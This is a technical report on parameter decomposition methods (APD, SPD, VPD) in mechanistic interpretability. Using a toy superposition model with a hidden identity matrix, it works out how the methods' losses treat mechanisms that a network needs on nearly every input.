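# Parameter decomposition methods and their handling of frequently active mechanisms

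## What parameter decomposition does and what counts as a frequently active mechanism

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The methods try to split a network's learned weights into a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any single input. If the split is good, a researcher can study the few parts behind an output and ignore the rest.

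That picture fits specialised knowledge, such as a fact about one city, better than it fits machinery that a network uses on nearly every input. A method that rewards rarely used parts could mishandle such machinery, which makes the machinery a good test of whether a decomposition has found the network's real parts.

### Weights, rank and ablation

A network turns an input into an output layer by layer. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies it by a grid of numbers, called a weight matrix, to get the next list. Usually it then adds a fixed list, called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The weights stay the same once training ends, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

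The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. A rank-one matrix, the simplest nonzero kind, has the form u vᵀ, a column times a row. Multiplying activations a by it gives u scaled by the number v·a, so the result always lies along u, and its size depends only on how much of the direction v the activations contain.

A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r or more rank-one matrices, but not fewer. Parameter decomposition relies on being able to use more than r. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, produces only r. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that it therefore cannot recover five separate functions from a matrix of rank two.

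Ablating a part means removing it and checking whether the output changes. When the weights are a sum of parts, this is easy to do by multiplying one term by zero, or by a factor between 0 and 1 for a partial ablation. A rank-one part can be removable for a given input because the activations have no component along v, so the part contributes zero, or because a later ReLU removes its contribution.

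### Why split the weights and not the activations

Most interpretability work starts from activations. The best-known approach, sparse dictionary learning, trains a small extra network to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can name each direction. But the network's computations are in its weights. Goodfire, the research company behind the newest decomposition method, points out in its *Paper Summary* that activations are only the inputs and outputs of those computations.

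*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example of this problem. Suppose a network represents red and blue squares and red and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four entries will learn "red square", "blue circle" and so on, because each object then takes one entry instead of two. These entries describe the activations correctly but misrepresent how the network uses them. Every object has a colour, so the network uses its colour mechanism on every input, but the dictionary replaces that mechanism with entries that each apply to only a fraction of inputs.

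Braun and colleagues make a related argument about dictionary size. A dictionary method can imitate a hidden layer that performs a linear map in d dimensions with more and more entries, each active more rarely, and its score keeps improving as entries are added. Researchers call this problem feature splitting. Parameter components must add up to the original weight matrix, so Braun and colleagues expect one d-dimensional component to be the best answer, with nothing to gain from more. They presented this as a thought experiment and had not yet tested it.

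There are practical reasons too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the newest method, observes that dictionary methods replace parts of the network with functions of a different form. That makes it hard to turn a finding into an edit of the weights, or to predict how the network will behave on other data.

The Apollo post concedes that activations are easier to work with than weights because they have far fewer dimensions. A commenter on the post objects that we can't judge a classifier's safety from a full account of its weights unless we know what the two classes are, and that the same weights can be safe on one set of problems and unsafe on another. This seems right, but the objection applies to analyzing weights alone, whereas parameter decomposition finds its parts by running the network on data.

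### The aims and the methods

All of a network's weights, put in one list, form a vector in what the papers call parameter space. A component is another vector in the same space and may involve one weight matrix or many. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact "The sky is blue" in one mechanism, which may involve neurons in several layers. Changing the weights along that mechanism's direction changes the output on inputs where the fact is used, but on all other inputs the weights along that direction could be set to zero without affecting the output.

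The same paper states three aims for a decomposition:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network's behaviour on any one input takes as few components as possible.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little machinery as possible, which in practice means low rank and few layers.

Each aim rules out decompositions that the others would allow. Treating the whole network as a single component is faithful and also minimal, since every input uses exactly one component, but that component isn't simple. Splitting the weights into individual numbers gives very simple components that add up exactly to the original network, but every input then uses a huge number of them. The inspiration is the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest adequate description of the data. The aims can conflict, so each method has settings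 for how much each aim counts, and someone has to choose them.

Minimality also has a loophole, because a decomposition can satisfy it while revealing nothing about the original network. Suppose someone trains a set of specialist networks unrelated to the original, calls them components, and adds a last component equal to the original weights minus all the others. The components now sum exactly to the original weights, and each input needs only one specialist. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require that the output stay about the same when the unneeded components are removed in any combination, wholly or partly. The specialist set fails this test because one specialist plus the last component computes nonsense. The 2026 paper makes this requirement a separate aim called mechanistic faithfulness.

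Three methods have these aims. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey at Apollo Research introduced the first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD trains whole components, and for each batch of inputs it runs the network with only a fixed number of the components that have the highest estimated influence on the output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced this with SPD, which trains rank-one pieces of individual matrices, called subcomponents. SPD drops the fixed number and instead learns to predict, for each input, how strongly each subcomponent resists ablation, a value between 0 and 1 called its causal importance.

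The third method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), dates from April 2026. It keeps SPD's subcomponents and learned importances, searches for the ablations that do the most damage, and adds a penalty on frequently active subcomponents. VPD is the first of the three methods that its developers have applied to a full language model, a small one with 67 million parameters.

### How often is a mechanism active?

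A mechanism's activation frequency is the share of inputs in a specified dataset on which ablating it would change the network's output. For a language model, each position in the text counts as one input, since the model makes a prediction at each position. A mechanism is frequently active if ablating it would change the output on most inputs or, in the extreme case, all of them.

A mechanism is "active" here when it affects the network's output. The VPD paper distinguishes this from responding to activations. A subcomponent may respond strongly to the activations at its own layer and still not affect the output, because something later in the network suppresses its effect. When a network packs many functions into few dimensions, such responses outnumber the ones that matter.

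The minimality aim presupposes that networks do not use all their mechanisms at once. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this in the VPD paper, arguing that a network which always used all of its mechanisms equally would have no separable parts to find. Their language model fits the assumption on average, using about 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents still alive after training at a given position, or 2.1 percent. But that average is compatible with a few subcomponents being used at every position. The paper counts a subcomponent as alive once its mean causal importance exceeds one in a million, so the possible range of frequencies is enormous, and none of the three aims rules out a part that is used everywhere. Minimality requires as few parts as possible, which still includes any part the network needs at every position.

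Biases are the first example of a frequently active mechanism, because the network adds the same bias on every input. In principle, a decomposition could treat biases like any other weights, as an extra column in each matrix. For simplicity, APD and SPD instead leave all the biases whole, as one component that is active on every input. This component is therefore built in, and the methods don't have to discover it. The APD paper notes in a footnote that this treatment is slightly inaccurate, since each feature's mechanism in its toy model would strictly include that feature's own entry of the bias.

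A better example is an identity matrix inside the network. It passes activations on unchanged, but every input needs it, because without it every later layer would receive zeros. Its correct description is undisputed, which makes it useful as a check. The SPD paper suggests inserting one into a large language model to see whether the decomposition recovers it as a single high-rank component. This would be a demanding test, because the activations passed between layers of the VPD language model have 768 dimensions. An identity placed there would consist of 768 rank-one pieces, all needed at essentially every position, compared with the 205 subcomponents that the model now uses on average (own calculation).

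It is not always clear which mechanisms are frequently active. In another small network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the APD paper treats the output matrix as 100 parts, about one for each function. The SPD paper treats the same matrix as a single block of rank 50 that the network uses for every function.

### The running example: a toy model with a hidden identity

The cleanest place to watch all this is a toy model small enough to work out by hand. It is a variant of the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to show how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. APD's developers decomposed the original version. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix in the middle:

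x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ I W x + b)

The input x is a list of five numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent (zero) 95 percent of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network's task is to reproduce its input. The matrix W has two rows and five columns, so it maps the five features into two dimensions. Each feature's direction in that space is given by its column of W, and the five directions can form a regular pentagon. The 2×2 identity matrix I leaves the two numbers unchanged. Wᵀ, the transpose of W, then maps them back to five numbers.

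Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a feature also affects other features' outputs. With unit-length columns arranged in a regular pentagon, a feature of size 1 adds 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and subtracts 0.81 from those of the other two before the ReLU (own calculation). The ReLU removes the negative contributions, and the bias can suppress the small positive ones. The network can therefore do without the columns of absent features, because most of what they would contribute never reaches the output.

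W should split into five rank-one pieces, one for each column, and the network needs each piece only when its feature is present. The identity has rank two, so it takes at least two rank-one pieces, and the network needs each of them on nearly every nonzero input. A piece u vᵀ is idle only when the activations are exactly perpendicular to v, which in a pentagon can happen for at most one of the five feature directions.

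The identity can be split into two pieces along the horizontal and vertical axes, the two diagonals, or any other pair of perpendicular directions. The sum is the same each time, so the choice of pieces is arbitrary and only the sum is meaningful.

How often the identity is needed depends on the data as much as on the network. At least one feature is present on 1 − 0.95⁵ of the inputs, or about 23 percent. The rest are all zeros and need neither W nor the identity. In the SPD paper's larger version, which has 40 features in 10 dimensions, at least one feature is present on 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ of the inputs, or about 87 percent.

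| Part of the network | 5 features, 2 dimensions | 40 features, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of W | 5 pieces, each needed on 5% of inputs | 40 pieces, each needed on 5% of inputs |
| Identity matrix | 2 pieces, each needed on up to 23% | 10 pieces, each needed on up to 87% |
| Biases | left whole, active by definition | left whole, active by definition |

The frequencies are this report's own calculations from the training settings in the SPD paper, while the counts of pieces come from the paper itself. In the small model, every non-empty input needs the identity, but more than three quarters of inputs are empty. Raising the chance of each feature from 5 to 50 percent would increase the share of inputs that need the identity from 23 to 97 percent, with the same weights. The version with 40 features is the fairer test of how the method handles frequent mechanisms.

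A wrong decomposition can also score better than the correct one on a plain count of active parts. Suppose each of the five features gets its own rank-one matrix, which passes on that feature's direction and nothing at right angles to it. An input with one feature then uses one piece, where the correct split uses two, and each piece is in use only 5 percent of the time. But for the regular pentagon the five matrices add up to 2.5 times the identity (own calculation), so the decomposition needs a further part to cancel the excess, like the leftover component in the loophole above. Whether a method accepts this decomposition depends on how strictly it tests its ablations and how heavily it penalises active parts. A method that penalises them too heavily could also treat the identity's pieces as removable when they are not. The question is whether the losses that APD, SPD and VPD minimise will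 keep such a mechanism whole, split it into pieces that look specialised, or lose it.

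## Working out in advance what an always-needed mechanism costs

APD, SPD and VPD all penalize a decomposition for the parts it uses on each input, so simple arithmetic gives the penalty on an always-needed mechanism before any training. The same arithmetic can show whether another decomposition would have a lower penalty and still pass the methods' tests. For a linear mechanism such as the toy model's identity matrix, there mostly isn't one.

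### Rank times frequency

The plainest version of the charge is one unit for every rank-one piece in use on an input, averaged over the dataset. A mechanism of rank r takes at least r rank-one pieces. If the network needs all of them on a fraction f of inputs, the average charge is

cost = r × f

and the total for a network is the sum over its mechanisms.

The methods' actual penalties are close to this. For APD, Braun and colleagues start from the total rank of the matrices in the active components, which is the same quantity before averaging. SPD and VPD sum the causal importances, each raised to a power p. When every importance is 0 or 1, the power makes no difference and the sum is the number of pieces in use.

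The table shows the formula's results for the two toy models with an identity matrix and for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, where each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs. The costs are upper estimates (own calculation) because they assume the network needs a piece whenever a feature that the piece serves is present.

| Network | Rarely needed part | Cost | Frequently needed part | Cost | Share of total |
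|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 5 columns of W, each on 5% | 0.25 | identity, rank 2, on 23% | 0.45 | 64% |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 40 columns of W, each on 5% | 2.0 | identity, rank 10, on 87% | 8.7 | 81% |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons | 100 pieces of the input matrix, each on 1% | 1.0 | output matrix, rank 50, on 63% | 31.7 | 97% |

In all three networks, one block accounts for most of the total. In the third network, the output matrix contributes about 32 times as much as the input matrix, even though it has half as many pieces.

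Rank matters as much as frequency. In VPD's four-layer language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found two subcomponents in the second layer's attention matrices that are causally important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of positions. Together they account for an average of 1.96 of the 18.9 subcomponents in use per position across all of that layer's matrices, or about a tenth, although they are only 2 of the layer's 848 alive subcomponents. They are still a small part of the whole model's total of 205 in use per position. Inserting a 768-dimensional identity would raise that total to 973, with the identity making up 79 percent of it (own calculation).

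A high penalty matters only when another set of pieces would have a lower one, because training then favours that set. How strongly it does so depends on the penalty's weight. For example, if the output matrix in the third network split into 100 pieces, one per function, its penalty would fall from 31.7 to 1.0.

### Five pieces instead of two

In the small toy model, the identity has a cost of 2 on a typical non-empty input. The obvious way to reduce this cost is to use the wrong decomposition described earlier, which has one piece per feature. W stores the features along the unit vectors v₀, v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, so the pieces are vₖvₖᵀ.

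Turning the plane by 72 degrees leaves the sum of the five pieces unchanged, so the sum must stretch every direction equally. Its two diagonal entries add up to 5, so it is 2.5 times the identity. Scaling each piece by 0.4 therefore gives a faithful decomposition, because the five scaled pieces sum to exactly the identity. However, the table shows what happens when the input is v₀ (own calculation).

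| Piece | Response to v₀ | Size of its contribution | Part of the contribution along v₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 216° | −0.81 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 288° | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sum | | | 1.00 |

The matching piece supplies only 0.4 of the output. The pieces at 144 and 216 degrees together supply more than that, because a piece vvᵀ responds as strongly to −v as to v. Every piece contributes something, so the network needs all five, whereas it would need two if the identity were split into two perpendicular pieces. Dropping the pieces at 72 and 288 degrees loses only 8 percent of the output, but three pieces remain in use, so tolerating some error doesn't make the idea work.

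In SPD, the penalty on five needed pieces at 0.4 strength is higher than 5 × 0.4 = 2, the total from before, because a causal importance measures whether a piece can be removed, regardless of its size. Bushnaq and colleagues make this point in a footnote to the SPD paper. In a dictionary method that penalises squared activations, splitting one active entry into two half-strength entries halves the penalty. In SPD, both halves of a needed subcomponent are still needed, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty goes up.

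APD's penalty does depend on size, but it leads to the same conclusion. In practice, APD replaces the rank with the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions), each raised to a power p below 1. The penalty for two perpendicular pieces of the identity is 2 for any p. For the five scaled pieces, it is 5 × 0.4ᵖ, which is 3.2 for p = 0.5 and 2.2 for p = 0.9, and falls to 2 only at p = 1 (own calculation).

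### Repairing the sum with a leftover

Without the scaling, each piece is sufficient on its own, since v₀v₀ᵀ returns v₀ in full. But the sum of the pieces is too large, so the decomposition isn't faithful.

Braun and colleagues use this failure to add up to argue against feature splitting, and Bushnaq and colleagues repeat the argument in the SPD paper. The argument isn't quite sufficient, because the scaled pieces do add up correctly, and the unscaled ones do too once a leftover component equal to −1.5 times the identity is included. On the input v₀, the four pieces that don't match together contribute 1.5v₀ and the leftover contributes −1.5v₀, so removing all five at once doesn't change the output. If a method compared the original output only with the output of the parts it marks as important, this decomposition would pass with half the penalty of the correct one.

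Testing other combinations exposes it (own calculation):

- Removing only the leftover makes the output 2.5 times too large.
- Keeping only the leftover and the matching piece gives an output of half the right size, pointing backwards.
- Keeping the matching piece and those at 72 and 216 degrees gives an output 1.9 times too long and 24 degrees off course.

Multiplying each supposedly unneeded part by its own random factor between 0 and 1 gives the correct output on average, but the root-mean-square error is 0.56 for an output of size 1.

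Bushnaq and colleagues make this argument in general terms in the VPD paper. They imagine splitting a two-dimensional mechanism into many specialised pieces and marking only one as important at a time. Random or adversarial masking then switches on many of the others too, so the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction. They also state the underlying rule that if two components can be removed only together, for instance because they cancel, both count as important. By that rule, the leftover and all five pieces are important on every one-feature input, so the count is at least 6.

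The reasoning extends to any linear map that the network needs in full. If nothing later in the network hides the contribution of a piece u vᵀ, that piece can be removed by itself only when the activations are perpendicular to v, which makes its contribution zero. Activations that vary freely in d dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular to a given direction, so the network needs every piece on almost every input. Since a map of rank d takes at least d pieces, the valid decomposition with the fewest active pieces has exactly d, all of them nearly always on. For such a map, r × f is a lower bound, and SPD's results on the toy models are consistent with it.

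The protection comes from both requirements together. Faithfulness ties the pieces to the network's actual weights, and ablation in every combination prevents the excess from being hidden in parts labeled unimportant.

### Why a transcoder can keep splitting

A transcoder is a dictionary method that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Each of its entries, called latents, detects one direction in the input and writes another to the output. If a transcoder keeps only the latent with the highest activation, five latents aligned with the five features reproduce the identity exactly on every one-feature input, using one latent per input. The latents don't have to add up to the layer's weights.

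Inputs that mix several features fall between the five directions, but adding latents can cover them. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, every input lies within 180/n degrees of one of them. The largest error, as a share of the input's size, is the sine of that angle, which is 59 percent for 5 latents, 16 percent for 20 and 3 percent for 100 (own calculation). The transcoder still uses one latent per input, and each latent is active less often as more are added. The score does not indicate when the number of latents matches the two dimensions of the map.

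Braun and colleagues trace the difference to what "active" means in the two methods. In a transcoder, a latent is active if it passes a threshold in the forward pass, which filters out interference from latents that point in similar directions. A parameter component is active if it has a causal influence on the output. The original network has no threshold that switches off v₁v₁ᵀ when the input is v₀, so a decomposition can't treat that piece as switched off. The same contrast between transcoders and VPD later appeared in measurements on a language model.

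### Does this leave the method with too little to do?

A commenter on the SPD paper considered this protection the method's weakness. The commenter argued that SPD can split a single linear map only by finding an exact basis, meaning a set of directions from which every feature can be read off without interference from the others. If there are too many features for that, SPD can only return the whole map. The commenter's example was the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. SPD splits its input matrix into 100 pieces, but these read 100 features from a 1,000-dimensional space, which is large enough to separate them exactly. SPD does not split the output matrix, which the commenter considered the interesting part. In the commenter's view, a useful description of an identity acting on five features would be five rank-one maps, one for each feature.

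The algebra behind the objection is right. If the toy model stored only two features in its two dimensions, along any two directions that don't lie on the same line, the identity could be split into two pieces that each respond to only one feature. At 5 percent per feature, their combined penalty would be 0.10, compared with 0.20 for two pieces that each respond to both features (own calculation). This no longer works with a third feature, because its direction is a combination of the other two and it needs both pieces. So the identity is an always-needed block partly because the matrix before it, W, packs five features into two dimensions, and five directions in a plane can't form a basis.

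One of SPD's developers replied that networks are not single linear maps. SPD should return a matrix whole only if the network uses it as one global linear transformation. If the matrix feeds into nonlinear functions that are sometimes off, SPD will usually split it into many pieces.

This holds in the toy model. Like the identity, the matrix Wᵀ has rank 2 and receives the same five overlapping directions, but it splits into five pieces that the network needs only 5 percent of the time each. It can split this way because each piece writes to a single output, which has its own ReLU. On the input v₀, the bias and the ReLUs set the outputs of the other four pieces to zero. Those outputs stay at zero when any of the four pieces are scaled by factors between 0 and 1, so the four can be ablated in any combination without changing the result. Without the ReLUs, the same matrix would be an always-needed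 block of rank 2 (own calculation).

The identity comes before the same ReLUs, but they don't help to split it. Each of its pieces writes along a direction in the plane, and Wᵀ spreads that contribution over all five outputs. With the five scaled pieces and the input v₀, removing the piece at 144 degrees lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.74 before the bias (own calculation), and the ReLUs don't remove this difference. A nonlinearity helps to split a matrix only if it can remove one piece's contribution without affecting those of the others.

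The commenter also expected the parts of a network in superposition to add up to more than its weights, since several computations share the same weights. The developer disagreed. In the developers' theory of superposition, the weights of the separate circuits add up to the network's weights. A space of activations can hold more feature directions than it has dimensions, but a network cannot have more circuits than weights, a limit Braun and colleagues also assume. W has ten weights, enough for five independent pieces. The 2×2 identity has only four, and the five pieces vₖvₖᵀ are all symmetric 2×2 matrices, which have three independent entries, so at least two of the five are combinations of the others (own calculation). This is another sign that the pieces describe the five features rather than five separate steps in the computation.

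The exchange also left open whether SPD can find more pieces in a matrix than the larger of its two dimensions. The commenter believed it never could. The developer disagreed, but conceded that none of the paper's toy models showed SPD doing so, and offered only a preliminary result from a tiny language model. The developer was also asked about a network that recognises more pairs of words than it has dimensions, and made a first guess that SPD would split the matrix that feeds the neurons into one piece per pair.

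VPD's language model is evidence against part of the objection. VPD decomposed 24 of the model's matrices, each of rank at most 768. If VPD had returned them all whole and at full rank, 18,432 pieces would be in use at every position, compared with the actual 205 (own calculation). So the method doesn't just return whole maps. The low count is weaker evidence that the splits are correct, because too strong a penalty can also make the method mark needed pieces as unneeded. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues describe most closely, the four attention matrices are each 768 by 768 and have 15, 48, 226 and 97 alive subcomponents, so none has more pieces than dimensions.

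The sharpest disagreement was over the output matrices of a transformer's neuron layers. The commenter expected SPD to struggle to break these up, because each has a direct route to the model's final output that doesn't pass through another neuron layer. The developer answered that reading out each circuit's result separately adds a lot of noise, so a network often can't do much better than use such a matrix as one global map. In that case, the correct decomposition leaves the matrix whole. The commenter expected real networks to arrange the interference so that it helps them, but the developer doubted that they could do so in general. The 100-function network can't settle this dispute about how networks compute, and the developer agreed that it was a poorer test case than the team had hoped.

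The objection is right about linear maps, and right that they leave the reader with a large block with no internal structure. But that's a defect only if the network treats the features differently inside the block. The identity treats all five features the same way, so splitting it into five feature-specific pieces would add a distinction that isn't in the network.

### Why the pieces inside a block are arbitrary

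SPD and VPD train only rank-one subcomponents, so even when they return the whole map, they return it in pieces. An always-needed block of rank r can be written as M = UVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the vectors u and v of its r pieces. For any invertible r×r matrix Q, replacing U with UQ and Vᵀ with Q⁻¹Vᵀ changes the individual pieces but leaves M the same, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. If the network needs all the new pieces as often as the old ones, the cost is still r × f, and none of the losses distinguishes between the two sets.

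This freedom leaves r² − r numbers to choose, because making u longer and v shorter by the same factor doesn't change a piece. That is 2 numbers for the small toy model's identity, 2,450 for the rank-50 output matrix, and 589,056 for a 768-dimensional identity (own calculation). In SPD's decomposition of the rank-50 matrix, the pieces look noisy and each responds to many features. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this harmless because the pieces are always active together and add up to the right matrix.

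Depending on the data, some choices of Q can need fewer pieces on average without being meaningful. If only one feature is ever present at a time, two pieces can be chosen so that two of the five features need one piece each and the other three need both. The average falls from 2 pieces to 1.6 (own calculation). But all ten possible pairs of features give the same average, and nothing in the network singles out one pair.

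The penalty narrows the choice of decomposition when some directions are used more often than others. Suppose that activations along one direction of a rank-two block are present on every input, and along the other on only 10 percent. Pieces that read the two directions separately incur a penalty of 1.1, while two pieces that each read a blend of both incur a penalty of 2.

It can't help when one matrix contains two unrelated mechanisms that the network needs on every input. Q can mix them as freely as it mixes the two halves of the identity, so they would come out as one block with no visible boundary. The two nearly always-needed subcomponents in VPD's language model can't mix this way because they belong to different matrices. Within a single matrix, a researcher who tries to interpret one piece of an always-needed block may be interpreting the choice of Q.

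## Decomposing with a fixed number of active components: APD

In APD, a researcher chooses a number k before training, and the method then runs the network with only k components per input on average. A mechanism that the network needs on nearly every input counts toward k nearly every time, so the right k depends on how many such mechanisms there are, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance.

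### One training step

APD starts with C random components, P₁ to P_C. Each has one entry for every weight in the network, so each takes as much memory as the network. For a network with 67 million weights, a thousand components would contain 67 billion numbers (own calculation). In the worst case, Braun and colleagues expect the resources APD needs to grow with the square of the number of weights.

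The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights θ* and the sum of the components:

L_faithfulness = MSE(θ*, Σ P_c)

APD then estimates how much each component matters for an input x. An exact answer would take a forward pass for every combination of ablations, so APD uses gradients instead. It runs the original network forward once and then backward once for each of its d outputs, which gives the slope of each output fₒ with respect to every weight. Multiplying the slopes by the entries of P_c and adding up the results predicts how much that output would change without P_c. APD combines these predictions into a single number, the attribution:

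A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( ∂fₒ/∂θ · P_c )² ]

This is a linear estimate, which fails when an output responds to large changes but not to small ones. The standard example is the softmax in a language model's attention layers, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. If one score is far above the others, small changes to it make almost no difference, so the attribution is close to zero even if removing the mechanism behind the score would change the output. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper worried that gradients could therefore miss what a network has learned to do reliably. This could well include frequently active mechanisms. The developers had tried ablating components one at a time instead, mostly on a small hand-built network, and noticed little difference, but their test networks have no softmax.

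Next comes the selection. APD pools the attributions of all components on all inputs in a batch and keeps the largest ones, k times the batch size in total. With k = 0.211 and 2,048 inputs, for example, it keeps 432. Because the budget covers the whole batch, an input with many active features can use more than k components and an empty input can use none. Let s_c(x) be 1 if APD keeps component c for input x, and 0 otherwise. A second forward pass uses only the kept components, and APD's minimality loss compares its output with the original:

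L_minimality = D( f(x, θ*), f(x, Σ s_c(x) P_c) )

D is a measure of distance such as the mean squared error. The loss measures only how well the kept components reproduce the output. It has no term for the number of components, because k already fixes it. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also compare the activations inside the network, because the components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

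The last part is the simplicity loss, the stand-in for rank described earlier, computed from the singular values λ of the kept components in all their matrices l:

L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_{c,l,m}|ᵖ

Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so APD stores each matrix as a sum of column-times-row pieces and penalises the sizes of the pieces. The full loss is L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity, where the researcher sets β and α.

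The minimality loss updates only the components that APD kept. In episode *41* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, described how this makes components specialise. If two components each hold part of a feature's mechanism and only one can be kept, APD keeps and updates the one with the higher attribution, which makes that component more likely to be kept next time.

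Filan asked what stops APD from learning two sets of components that do the same job on different inputs, since each input would still use the same number of components. Their answer was that training pushes both sets towards the parts the network uses, so the sets should merge. For a mechanism that every input needs, faithfulness gives a more direct reason, because the components must sum to the network's weights and two full-strength copies of the identity would sum to twice the identity.

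This procedure falls short of the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination. APD trains only on the case where all components outside the top k are completely removed, and relies on the attributions for the other combinations.

The developers also tried a version without k that penalises the attributions themselves. It worked less well in early tests, but they didn't know why and didn't explore it thoroughly.

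### The description-length argument

Braun and colleagues derive the minimality and simplicity losses from the number of bits needed to record which components mattered on an input, and how much. Suppose every component has rank one. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and recording its attribution takes a fixed number of bits, α. An input with n active components then takes n(log₂ C + α) bits, which is much less than the Cα bits needed to list every attribution if n is small.

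If two rank-one pieces are always active together, naming them separately is wasteful. As two components they cost 2 log₂ C + 2α bits, and as one component of rank two they cost log₂ C + 2α. In general, the description length of an input is

L_MDL(x) = Σ over active components of ( log₂ C + α · rank(P_c) )

where the rank is the total over all the component's matrices. The first term counts active components and leads to the minimality loss. The second leads to the simplicity loss.

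This favours keeping the identity as a single component. In the toy model with 40 features in 10 dimensions, with C = 50 and α = 8 bits, the identity takes 86 bits per input to describe as one component and 136 bits as ten (own calculation).

The setting α also determines when pieces that are only sometimes active together should merge. For two rank-one pieces with the same frequency, merging saves bits if each is active on more than 2α / (2α + log₂ C) of the inputs where the other is active. With the same numbers, this threshold is 74 percent (own calculation). A very large α keeps every component at rank one, and α = 0 merges the whole network. But two unrelated mechanisms that the network needs on every input are always active together, so the formula favours merging them for any finite α, even if they are in different layers.

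A commenter on the developers' announcement of the paper questioned the rank term, asking why a rank-two component should need 2α bits instead of α when APD computes one attribution per component, whatever its rank. One of the developers answered that the attribution of each rank-one piece was meant to be recorded separately, but agreed that this part of the argument was unsatisfying, since a sender could add up the attributions before passing them to a receiver who only needs to know which components to switch on. The commenter noted that a rank penalty would still be a natural definition of simplicity, though it would no longer follow from the description length.

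Without the rank term, describing the identity would take 14 bits instead of 86. Merging any two components would also never lengthen the description, because the merged component is active no more often than the two originals combined. The shortest description would then treat the whole network as one component (own calculation). The rank term therefore keeps the components separate, but the developers hadn't found a convincing justification for it.

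### What an always-needed mechanism costs in APD

A mechanism that the network always needs takes up one of the top k places on every input, and APD adds its singular values to the simplicity loss each time.

Each active component takes one place in APD's top-k selection, whatever its rank. In the model with 40 features, the network needs the identity on 87 percent of inputs, so a single identity component would take an average of 0.87 places per input, while ten rank-one components would take 8.7. The simplicity loss is the same either way, 0.87 × 10 = 8.7, because all ten singular values are 1 (own calculation). The top-k rule therefore favors keeping the identity as a single component.

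But each place a component takes is one that another component could have used. Each of the 40 features is present on 5 percent of inputs, so an input has 2.0 features on average. Including the identity, the network needs 2.0 + 0.87 = 2.87 components per input on average (own calculation). A researcher who knows about the features but not the identity would naturally choose k = 2. In a batch of 2,048 inputs, k = 2 allows 4,096 uses of components, but the network needs about 5,880.

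A rough calculation of the attributions shows that APD couldn't use the correct components properly with k = 2, even if it had already found them. On an input with one feature, the feature's component has twice the attribution of the identity, because the model uses W twice (once transposed) and the identity only once. If all the attributions are ranked and overlaps between features are ignored, the identity would be selected on about 60 percent of inputs instead of 87 percent, and the feature components would lose about 30 percent of their selections (own calculation). The identity would be missing on inputs where all the features are weak, and the other components selected there would be useless, because nothing gets from W to Wᵀ without the identity.

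### Moving the identity into the feature components

Training can reduce this error by moving the identity's weights into the feature components. Each component would then hold its column w of W and the piece wwᵀ of the middle matrix, which passes that feature on. If the 40 columns have unit length and spread evenly over the ten dimensions, these pieces add up to four times the identity. APD can correct for the excess by subtracting 0.075 times the identity from each of the 40 components. The earlier version of this trick instead put the excess into a separate leftover component, which wouldn't work well here because that component would have a high attribution and APD would select it.

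The decomposition sums exactly to the original weights and needs only 2.0 components per input. On an input with one feature, the matching component alone returns 92.5 percent of the correct signal. This share is 1 − 1/d + 1/n for n features in d dimensions, so the same kind of decomposition returns only 70 percent in the small model with five features in two dimensions (own calculation).

The simplicity loss even favours the wrong answer here (own calculation, for 40 features):

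| | Correct components | Identity moved into feature components |
|---|---|---|
| Places needed per input | 2.87 | 2.0 |
| Simplicity loss with p = 0.9 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| Total rank of active components | 10.7 | 22 |

Each of the altered components has rank ten in the middle matrix, so a loss that counted ranks would be higher for them than for the correct components. But nine of the ten singular values are only 0.075, and these add little to the simplicity loss at p = 0.9, the value Braun and colleagues used for the original model with 40 features. The simplicity loss would be lower for the correct components only if p were below about 0.38.

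The altered components do make larger errors when several features are present, because each component also acts on the other features. Ablating the unselected components in other combinations, which APD never does during training, would also expose the altered components, because those left on would send signals to outputs that should be zero.

A budget of k = 3 would fit the correct decomposition, with about 4 percent to spare, but only if APD represents the identity in one component. If the identity is still split across ten components, as it might be early in training, the network needs 10.7 components per input, far more than k = 3 allows. Bushnaq and colleagues later reported that APD failed to find the correct mechanisms in the models with a hidden identity. They gave no details, so this arithmetic is only a possible explanation.

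### Results on the toy model of superposition

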